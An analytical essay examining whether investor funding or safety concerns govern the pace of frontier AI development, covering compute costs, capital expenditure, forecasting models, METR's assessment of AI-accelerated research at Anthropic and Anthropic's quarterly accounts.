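# Do investor expectations or safety considerations set the pace of AI progress?

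## The claim and what would make it true

The pace of AI progress is how fast the most capable AI models improve. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train those models, and people disagree about what sets their speed. A common view is that frontier AI advances about as fast as investors will pay for, and that safety considerations (reasons to slow, limit or withhold a model because of the harm it could do) make little difference. If that view is right, a developer's promises of caution matter less than its financing, and anyone who wants slower progress has to influence the funding or seek rules that bind every company. If it is wrong, much depends on the judgement of a few executives and their safety staff.

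### Who builds frontier AI, and who pays

In a September 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin listed four top companies: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok).

All four need enormous amounts of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a model to make it better at predicting text or solving problems, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to research cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, and projected $1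 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. An analysis by Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, listed in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), found that compute makes up most of what AI companies spend.

AI developers differ in where their money comes from. Google's parent company, Alphabet, can fund AI from its large profits in advertising and cloud computing. Bank of America's analysts expected Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to make a combined $795 billion or so of capital expenditure in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had no older business to fund them. They have depended on outside capital, so every year or so they have had to persuade investors that a larger sum will pay off.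 In September 2026 both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. A company's dependence on outside capital can change, though. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic had by then had two profitable quarters in a row.

Investor expectations may constrain a developer that depends on outside capital more than they constrain Alphabet. Such a developer may have to cut its plans within months if investors have doubts, while Alphabet could keep paying for AI, though its share price would fall somewhat.

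### Russell's statement

The clearest recent advocate of the claim is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote one of the field's standard textbooks. In an interview at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, reported in AFP's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Russell said he believes that each of the chief executives of the main AI companies "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally" because their investors would fire them. He said that some executives had said as much in public and some had told him privately.

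This argument involves two penalties, both given in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026): competitors would overtake the company, and investors would oust its head. Russell himself paired them later that year in a podcast interview, which Gardels reported in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. He said that a chief executive who held back the next system until researchers knew how to control it would lose the job and see the company go out of business. Dismissal depends on who holds the votes, which differs between developers, but a company could lose customers to a rival whoever holds the votes, even if its owners are very patient.

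The statement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Russell can report what executives told him, but he named no board that had fired anyone for slowing down. An executive who tells a worried scientist "I would stop if I could" also has something to gain from being believed, whether or not the claim is true.

Others reach a similar conclusion without relying on the firing. Karpf describes companies racing "to win market share and attract investor cash". Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

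### Four steps

Taken apart, the claim is a chain:

1. The returns that investors expect determine how much funding developers get.
2. Funding determines how fast models improve.
3. Investors or rivals punish a developer that slows down alone.
4. Safety concerns therefore change the pace little.

Each link could fail while the others hold.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how returns are likely to affect funding. With costs in the hundreds of billions and returns uncertain, investors pay for some compute, then see what the resulting products earn before deciding whether to fund more. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) likewise makes continued exponential growth in compute conditional on revenue growing fast enough to justify it. These are arguments about what investors would do, and nobody has yet observed them doing it at this scale. Transformer's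 *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* points out that some backers give little weight to ordinary financial modelling because they see the prize as artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of what people can. A small chance of an enormous payoff is still an expected return, but next quarter's revenue may barely affect it.

Funding would not set the pace of AI progress if money could not buy compute quickly enough, or if progress came from another source. Both are possible. Epoch AI expects larger projects to take longer to build, whatever their budget. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI models had become better at helping to build their successors. Progress can speed up in this way without a matching increase in funding.

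One developer that slowed down and kept its investors, customers and chief executive would be a counterexample to the claim that slowing down is punished. Chuck Carlson, who runs an investment firm in Indiana, predicted to Reuters that once OpenAI and Anthropic have public shareholders, those shareholders will demand growth. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay the company's stock-market listing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. His remark counts against Carlson's prediction, because a chief executive who feared investors above all else would not normally say that.

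The final step, the conclusion, holds only if the penalty is large enough to deter. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and in the same passage said that Anthropic had many times given up revenue, or substantial parts of its lead, for the sake of its mission. Amodei is hardly a neutral witness to that, but if even some of it is accurate, a developer can feel the pressure and sometimes accept the loss anyway. The chain also doesn't count against limits on everyone at once. Russell's executives cannot stop *alone*, which is why developers who call for a slowdown tend to call for a joint one.

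### What it means to "decide" the pace

The claim that investors set the pace of AI progress is about what would happen if their expectations changed. In one hypothetical case, the returns they expect from AI fall by half while concern about safety stays the same. In another, concern about safety doubles while expected returns stay the same. The claim is true if progress would slow sharply in the first case and barely change in the second. If the pace would change substantially in both, then both forces matter, and the useful question is how much.

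A formula from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes this concrete. Slightly simplified, it reads:

pace = research productivity × √(research share × total compute)

Research productivity is the amount of improvement a given amount of research yields. It rises as models get better, because models help with the research. The research share is the fraction of a developer's compute used to make models more capable. The rest is used to serve customers or do safety research. The square root represents diminishing returns, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

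Investors mostly affect a developer's total compute, while safety considerations mostly affect the share of it that goes to capability research. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, puts half of them into capability research, and has a research productivity of 1. Its pace is the square root of its research compute, √50, or about 7.1. If a loss of funding cuts total compute to 50 units, the pace falls to √25, or 5, a drop of 29%. If total compute stays at 100 units but safety concerns cut the research share from a half to a quarter, the pace also falls to 5. With both changes, it falls to about 3.5, half its original value. The pace depends on the product of total compute and research share, so neither force alone sets it in this example.

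The two are not equally strong in practice, though, and Gan's illustrative numbers suggest why. In that baseline, capability research gets 50% of compute and safety research 5%. Double the safety share to 10%, take the difference out of capability research, and the pace falls by only about 5%. Take it from customers instead and the pace does not fall at all, though revenue might. Total compute, meanwhile, doubles every six months in the same baseline, so a developer that halved its research share would be back at its old pace half a year later, even with no gain in productivity. One-off concessions to safety get swamped when money is pouring in. But the research share can also go to zero, and then no amount of funding produces progress. (The square root and the shares are Gan's assumptions, not measurements. Nor would a collapse in expected returns remove chips already in place. It would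 slow the buying of new ones, so the effect would take time to show.)

Researchers have tried to estimate how much both investment and safety considerations shift the dates of AI progress. The best attempt for investment is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). It uses a measure from the testing organisation METR called the time horizon: the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes successfully half the time. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the model projects that AI capable of month-long tasks will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The model treats compute as the only bottleneck on new ideas, so it excludes the self-reinforcing progress that Amodei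 describes. Including that progress might make the four-year delay a good deal shorter.

On the safety side, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of barring developers from using a newly trained model for AI research until a waiting period has passed. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Because both estimates rest on one model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

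A lasting slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress by years, while a two- or three-month waiting period for safety would delay it by months. This difference doesn't settle which factor sets the pace, because the slowdown is a large shock and the waiting period is a mild rule. A five-year halt for safety would have a larger effect than either. A fair test has to compare changes of similar size, but there is no agreed unit for measuring concern about safety.

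The two forces also affect each other. When industry leaders called for slower development in September 2026, shares in chip makers fell, so talk about safety changed what investors expected. But Erik Kratz, an investment manager quoted by Reuters, argued that a credible safety framework would make long-term spending on AI easier to finance.

None of this requires anyone to have chosen the pace. No wheat farmer sets the price of wheat, yet a farmer who asks double will sell nothing. Similarly, competition for funds and customers could set the pace of AI progress even if every frontier developer would prefer to go slower and no investor has ever asked for haste. Neither a lack of shareholder letters demanding speed nor a chief executive's sincere wish to slow down would therefore refute Russell. Amodei applies Adam Smith's "invisible hand" to a pressure in the opposite direction, in which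 one company's good safety practices push rivals who want to hire the same people to follow.

### Three things people call pace

Arguments about the speed of AI progress often go wrong because people measure different things. Some measure the pace of research inside the companies, which is how fast the best models improve whether or not outsiders can use them. Others measure the pace of public releases, or the expected pace, which is how fast forecasters think AI will improve.

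A developer can slow its releases without slowing its research. If it finishes a model but doesn't release it, its researchers can keep working, and they can use the chips that would have served the model to the public. Russell's two versions of the argument differ on this point. "Disarm" suggests an end to development, whereas the executive in the podcast only declines to release the next system. Investors would notice a missing product before they noticed slower research, because products bring in revenue.

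A delay in training can leave research almost untouched, so the length of the delay is a poor measure of how much AI progress slows. Late in 2026 Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because other research and development continued.

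Expected pace is a belief, and it rests on weaker evidence. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a forecast from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI speeds up their coding. Their estimate rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, and the forecasters suspect it is too high. Forecasts also depend on assumptions about spending. The two dates in the work of Whitfill and colleagues, 2029 and 2033, differ only because they use different guesses about OpenAI's spending.

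Investors also trade on those beliefs about the pace of progress. In Kratz's reading of the September sell-off, chip makers' shares fell further than those of the big cloud companies because chip makers had the most to lose if models improved more slowly. The prices investors set affect how much compute developers can afford next.

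## How expected returns become computing power and faster progress

A developer that wants more compute in 2028 has to order much of it in 2026, before it knows what it will earn, because building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. The chips it has today therefore depend on what it and its backers expected it to earn a year or two ago. If investors change their minds, research speeds up or slows down only after a similar delay.

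### From a forecast to a better model

The process starts with a revenue forecast. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten times. Investors use such forecasts to value the whole company. If Anthropic listed on the stock market at $2 trillion, much of that price would be for future sales. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, calculated in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that this price would be about 31 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in July 2026, but only a little over ten times the revenue projected for 2028.

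A higher valuation lets a developer raise more money from the same slice of ownership. Selling 5% of a company brings in $50 billion if investors value it at $1 trillion, but only $25 billion if they value it at half that. The developer uses the money to back compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years. When the capacity arrives, the developer uses some of it for training and experiments and the rest for inference, which means running finished models for customers. If the research goes well, better models bring in more revenue, and the next forecast goes up.

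Any of these steps can fail. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he was fairly sure how fast the technology would improve but much less sure whether revenue would follow perhaps one year later, perhaps two, or conceivably five. Investors can become less willing to fund AI for reasons that have little to do with it, such as higher interest rates. A training run can produce a weaker model than expected. Even a better model may earn less than expected if a rival gives away something nearly as good, and Rolfes thinks cheap open models from the chip maker Nvidia could put pressure on Anthropic's prices.

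A developer cannot avoid this by putting every chip into research. Amodei argues that a company with no customers could not raise money or sign compute deals for the following year. He also argues that a company that only served customers would soon lose them because its model would be outdated. Each developer therefore divides its compute between the two, and he used half and half as a round number. A developer only partly controls the split in a given year, since it buys the compute before it knows how much customers will want.

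### Ordering compute two years ahead

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and must now order the compute it will use in two years. By then, customers will want $90 billion worth of its services a year if its revenue triples annually, or $1 trillion worth if it grows tenfold annually. Under Amodei's simplified figures for the industry, each dollar of inference compute supports three dollars of sales, and the developer plans to spend as much on research compute as on inference. It should then order compute worth two-thirds of its expected revenue, which is $60 billion if revenue triples each year and $667 billion if it grows tenfold. These figures exclude salaries and other costs.

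| Compute ordered, per year | Customers want $90 billion | Customers want $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $30 billion profit | $30 billion profit, $910 billion of lost sales |
| $200 billion | $110 billion loss | $100 billion profit, $700 billion of lost sales |
| $667 billion | $577 billion loss | $333 billion profit |

A developer that orders too little misses out on $303 billion in profit but stays in business, while one that orders too much loses $577 billion in cash that it does not have. Even a developer that cared only about expected profit, not the risk of bankruptcy, should place the largest order only if it thinks the chance of tenfold growth is above two-thirds. (At exactly two-thirds, the expected profit on the largest order is ⅔ × 333 − ⅓ × 577, or $30 billion, the same as on the smallest.) These figures cover a single year, but compute contracts can run for several,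 and over five years the largest order comes to about $3.3 trillion.

Amodei described the same problem with Anthropic's own numbers. At the start of 2026 its annualised revenue was about $10 billion, after growing tenfold each year. On that trend, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, there was "no hedge on earth" that could save it (also reported in Fortune, 2026). He added that a year's delay would be fatal too, as would growth of five times a year instead of ten. Revenue would then be $100 billion or $250 billion respectively, against a bill of $1 trillion.

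The $800 billion example holds only for a company that spends all its expected revenue on compute. With the margins in Amodei's simplified figures, the developer would order $667 billion and still make $133 billion if revenue fell a fifth short. But it would not survive the year's delay or the fivefold growth, so a moderate error in the predicted growth rate can ruin a buyer that orders for the best case. Amodei has a commercial reason to present Anthropic's smaller orders as prudence, and he said some competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet".

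It may seem backwards, but research speeds up when the developer overestimates demand. In the bottom left of the table, the developer needs only $30 billion of compute for its customers, which leaves $637 billion for research, nearly twice what it planned. Its models improve faster until it runs out of money. In the top right, customers want far more than the developer can supply, so it is tempted to take compute away from research. Moving all $60 billion of that compute to inference would double its sales to $180 billion, but its models would stop improving. For a year or two, then, progress depends more on what investors expected than on what customers pay.

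### More compute or better methods

Besides more compute, progress comes from methods that get more out of the same chips, such as better model designs, cleaner training data and better ways of training. Researchers usually measure these gains by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates for pretraining and found that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, with error bars that its reviewer called "almost comically wide". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known figures that are close together: an older Epoch estimate that the required compute halves every eight months, Amodei's guess of a gain of about four times a year, and a finding of about three times a year by Gundlach and colleagues.

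Training compute doubles about twice a year, and methods that improve threefold a year add the equivalent of 1.6 more doublings. That suggests a little over half of the growth in effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) comes from more chips. This share depends heavily on the estimate for methods. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found that the efficiency with which developers can reach abilities other models already have improves about 60-fold a year, which would reduce compute's share to a quarter. But matching an existing ability is easier than reaching a new one, so the 60-fold figure probably overstates how fast methods advance the frontier.

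Dividing the credit this way also hides how much the gains from better methods depend on compute. The standard example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments that compared it with an older design, the LSTM. In small training runs, switching to the Transformer improved results as much as using about six times as much compute. In runs a hundred times larger, the switch was equivalent to using 28 times as much. A developer that had the idea but not the chips would have gained far less from it. Researchers also need chips to find out which ideas work, so Whitfill and colleagues treat investment in compute as a source of better methods too. Investment in compute therefore contributed to some of the progress that these estimates credit to methods.

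Yet progress can speed up sharply when someone finds a new way to use compute. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That was roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and to reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. They were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which also takes compute, but nobody could have predicted the size of the gain from a budget.

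### How much investment would be worth making

How much should the world spend on all this? Epoch AI hosts an economic model, *GATE* (2025), that tries to compute the answer. It has three parts: one turns investment into effective compute, another uses the compute to automate tasks, and the last works out what automation does to output, consumption and further investment. In simplified form, these are its main relations:

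1. effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency
2. share of tasks automated = f(effective compute), where f rises as compute grows
3. output = [average over all tasks of (amount done)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero
4. output = consumption + investment

Investment pays for chips and for research that improves chips and software, but frictions make very fast growth expensive. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest over time to maximize the benefit people get from consumption, giving less weight to later benefits. The planner keeps investing until another dollar spent on AI would do no more good than a dollar consumed now.

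The third relation has the largest effect on the answer. A negative ρ means that tasks complement one another, so the tasks AI cannot do limit the value of those it can. If ρ = −1, for example, and workers stay where they are, output only about doubles when AI makes half of all tasks a hundred times more productive, but rises a hundredfold when AI does the same for every task. Most of the gain arrives near full automation, so a patient planner will spend heavily for years before the returns look good.

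Real investors have less reason to spend than this planner, who counts every benefit to everyone and cannot go bankrupt. Investors get only what the developer manages to charge. For example, Amodei has said that if AI helps cure diseases, it is unclear how much of the gain would go to the AI company. *GATE* shows that enormous investment can make sense if full automation is within reach, but its optimum does not predict what shareholders will fund. The four relations also omit the harm AI could do. Including it would lower the best level of investment by an amount that depends on how likely and how bad the harm is.

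### What money cannot buy quickly

When pressed on why Anthropic had not ordered $10 trillion of compute for 2027, Amodei first answered that nobody could produce it. He estimated that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, roughly tripling each year. AI companies measure data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. At that growth rate, the industry would build around 300 gigawatts in 2029, which would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year at his price of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt. That growth would need factories, turbines and grid connections that take years to build, however much a buyer offers.

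Chips do improve while buyers wait. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the industry's raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times. It also estimated that month that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Companies can therefore keep buying more useful work for some time, but one that quadruples its budget won't necessarily get four times as many chips if everyone else is bidding for them.

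A contract may also be signed long before the data centre is working. Rolfes distinguishes capacity that a developer has contracted from capacity that is "powered, permitted and online". He told Morningstar that if a project is late, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers or pay more for scarce compute elsewhere. He thinks buying from several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection.

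Local opposition causes some of the delay. Tom Lauricella, who interviewed Rolfes for Morningstar, said that opposition to data centres was growing around the United States and becoming a big election-year issue. Rolfes listed it among the causes of late projects, along with grid connections and construction bottlenecks. Developers can often build elsewhere, so one town's refusal can delay capacity by months without removing it from the industry's plans. If enough towns refuse, progress could slow for reasons unrelated to investors or the dangers of AI.

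The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described it as plausible that a shortage of data or energy would slow progress before 2030, and equally plausible that progress would accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. By late 2026 there was evidence that progress was accelerating.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

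The estimate that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

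Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could accelerate other developers. The missing material includes estimates of how fast methods are improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that readers have to take this on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

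Anthropic's speed-up in the public numbers may simply be the gain from reasoning models that OpenAI had already made. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Each company therefore doubled its pace once. METR acknowledges that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but it saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and it still attributed the pace a year later mostly to AI. The evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 80% figure.

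In METR's other analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses that OpenAI published for 13 models, tested on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

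That is not a sevenfold acceleration in AI progress, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether, as Kaplan (2026) stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's own curve. The starting rate was also very low. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining scores barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its models became far more useful. Mowshowitz also mentions a suspicion that the bend in the curve is partly a measurement artefact. He doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

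Even if the bend is real, AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research to unused compute. OpenAI's president had described the model released around the time of the bend as two years of research arriving at once. If gw is right, the money explanation would still predict the burst, but with a delay, because investors paid for the chips before OpenAI learned to use them. We cannot tell from the loss figures alone whether this happened or AI did the research.

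### Whether automated research still needs investors

If AI is now doing much of the research, developers might depend less on the people who fund their compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI would have to add to research labour to double the pace of progress. If compute and methods previously contributed equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speed at which methods improve is proportional to the square root of their product, so with experiment compute unchanged, a speed-up of two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's guess for late 2026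 is about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

That reasoning assumes Anthropic did not give its researchers more compute to go with their new AI help. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it surely would have. When ideas become cheap to produce and code, a developer gains most by buying more tests of those ideas. He uses this formula:

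software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by some amount and the developer multiplies research compute by the same amount, AI accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and compute for 45%. METR attributed 80% of the total acceleration to AI. Under this split, 44% of the total comes from AI itself and 36% from research compute. This split doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because the compute that a developer uses for experiments is separate from training compute.

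Tadepalli's argument is weakest on the price of extra compute. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, he assumes that each additional unit costs the same as the last but concedes that this is probably false. Anthropic has to bid for scarce chips or take them from customers. If the cost of an extra unit rose about two and a half times with every doubling of research compute, AI would regain credit for the full 80%. An increase that steep seems unlikely for a company whose compute spending is quadrupling each year, so compute probably deserves some of the credit.

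The same formula suggests roughly what would happen if funding stopped. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten. Software progress would then be ten times as fast if research compute also grew tenfold, and about three and a half times as fast if compute stayed the same. A developer that already had its chips could therefore speed up for a while without new money from investors, which was much less true when only people did the research. But it would progress at only about a third of the speed possible with ten times the compute, and perhaps less, since the formula may overstate how well labour can substitute for experiments.

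A developer that automates its research would still have to keep paying for the chips it has, because the AI systems doing the research run on them. It would depend somewhat less on scarce human experts and more on compute. If revenue from customers didn't cover the cost of that compute, the developer would have to persuade investors to fund it. Automated research weakens the link between this year's funding and this year's progress, but over several years the link probably holds, unless AI finds methods so efficient that existing chips are enough.

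How a developer divides its compute also matters, and outsiders know very little about it. METR planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

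## How much money has gone into AI and where it comes from

Company accounts show the money in AI more clearly than they show how developers divide their chips. Listed companies must report what they spend, earn and owe every quarter, and Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 so it could sell shares to the public.

### What the cloud companies spend

Much of the money passes through a few cloud companies, which build data centres for their own AI work and rent capacity to other developers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (long-lasting assets, in this case mostly chips and data centres) between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect the total for 2026 to be $720 billion to $740 billion. They have not given totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend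 "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely unless there is serious "pacing" of the AI market, an allusion to the slowdown that Amodei and others have called for.

Forecasters include more companies in their totals. The research firm TrendForce tracks nine, four of them Chinese. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports TrendForce's totals. The 2025 figure below is calculated using TrendForce's estimate that spending would rise 106% in 2026.

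| Companies | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft (own guidance) | | $720–740 billion | higher, no figure |
| Those four and Oracle (Bank of America) | | about $795 billion | nearly $1.08 trillion |
| Those five and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu (TrendForce) | about $465 billion | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

Subtracting the 2026 forecast for the five American companies from TrendForce's forecast for all nine leaves about $160 billion for the four Chinese companies, a fifth of the American total. This is a rough estimate, because the two forecasters may count spending differently. Their 2027 forecasts differ by more than $400 billion, probably more than Chinese spending could explain. TrendForce's total also leaves out smaller Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

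Capital expenditure is an imperfect measure of investment in AI. It includes spending that has little to do with AI. Only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud business. It can also miss data centres that a company rents. Meta is paying a fifth of the $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, with other investors paying the rest, and will lease the buildings once they open in 2028 and 2029. A lower figure does not necessarily reflect a loss of confidence. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

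### Profits, shares and debt

For years the cloud companies could pay for all this out of what their businesses earned. Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, measures how much they have left over. The four companies had $209 billion left in the year to September 2025 but only $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they brought in. (Google's shortfall was $9.1 billion, though a European fine and the cost of stocking chips for sale added to it.)

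Companies cover such a gap from savings or by borrowing. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. That is about two-fifths of the four companies' planned capital expenditure, although some of the borrowing may pay for other things.

The source of the money affects how easily a company can slow down. Suppose a developer holds back a product for a year because it seems dangerous. If it built its data centres from profits, it loses a year of sales but has no debt to repay. The same is true if it raised $50 billion by selling shares, though a lower share price would make it harder to raise more. If it borrowed the $50 billion at 9%, it must pay $4.5 billion in interest that year and eventually repay the $50 billion. A commitment to buy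 computing power has a similar effect, because the developer must pay whether or not it has anything new to sell. As the industry moves from spending profits to borrowing and signing long contracts, delay becomes more expensive.

Among the developers that depend on outside capital, OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now includes xAI, raised $75 billion in its June share sale, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic raises $81.3bn in IPO at $83 a share* (2026). Only part of that money is for AI, because SpaceX also has to pay for rockets. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it listed, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which analyzes the October filing.

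### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic amended its filing on November 2 to add third-quarter figures, which Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The table combines them with a preliminary figure for the second quarter of 2025 that Bloomberg obtained and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) printed. The first quarter of 2026 is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

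| Quarter | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $0.8 billion | |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |

Customers took over most of Anthropic's running costs from investors within about a year. In 2025 the company had $12.65 billion in operating expenses, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, and nearly $4.6 billion in revenue, according to Reuters' account of a draft prospectus, as summarised in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Investors therefore covered about 64 cents of every dollar it spent that year, compared with about 3 cents in the third quarter of 2026. Karpf's remark in September that Anthropic had had two profitable quarters in a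 row doesn't match the operating figures, which show only one.

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Amodei had defended small compute orders as prudent, but customers wanted more than Anthropic had ordered, so it rented more on short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones. Anthropic could afford the extra expense, with an operating margin of 15% excluding the donation charges and pay in shares, down from 19% the quarter before, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

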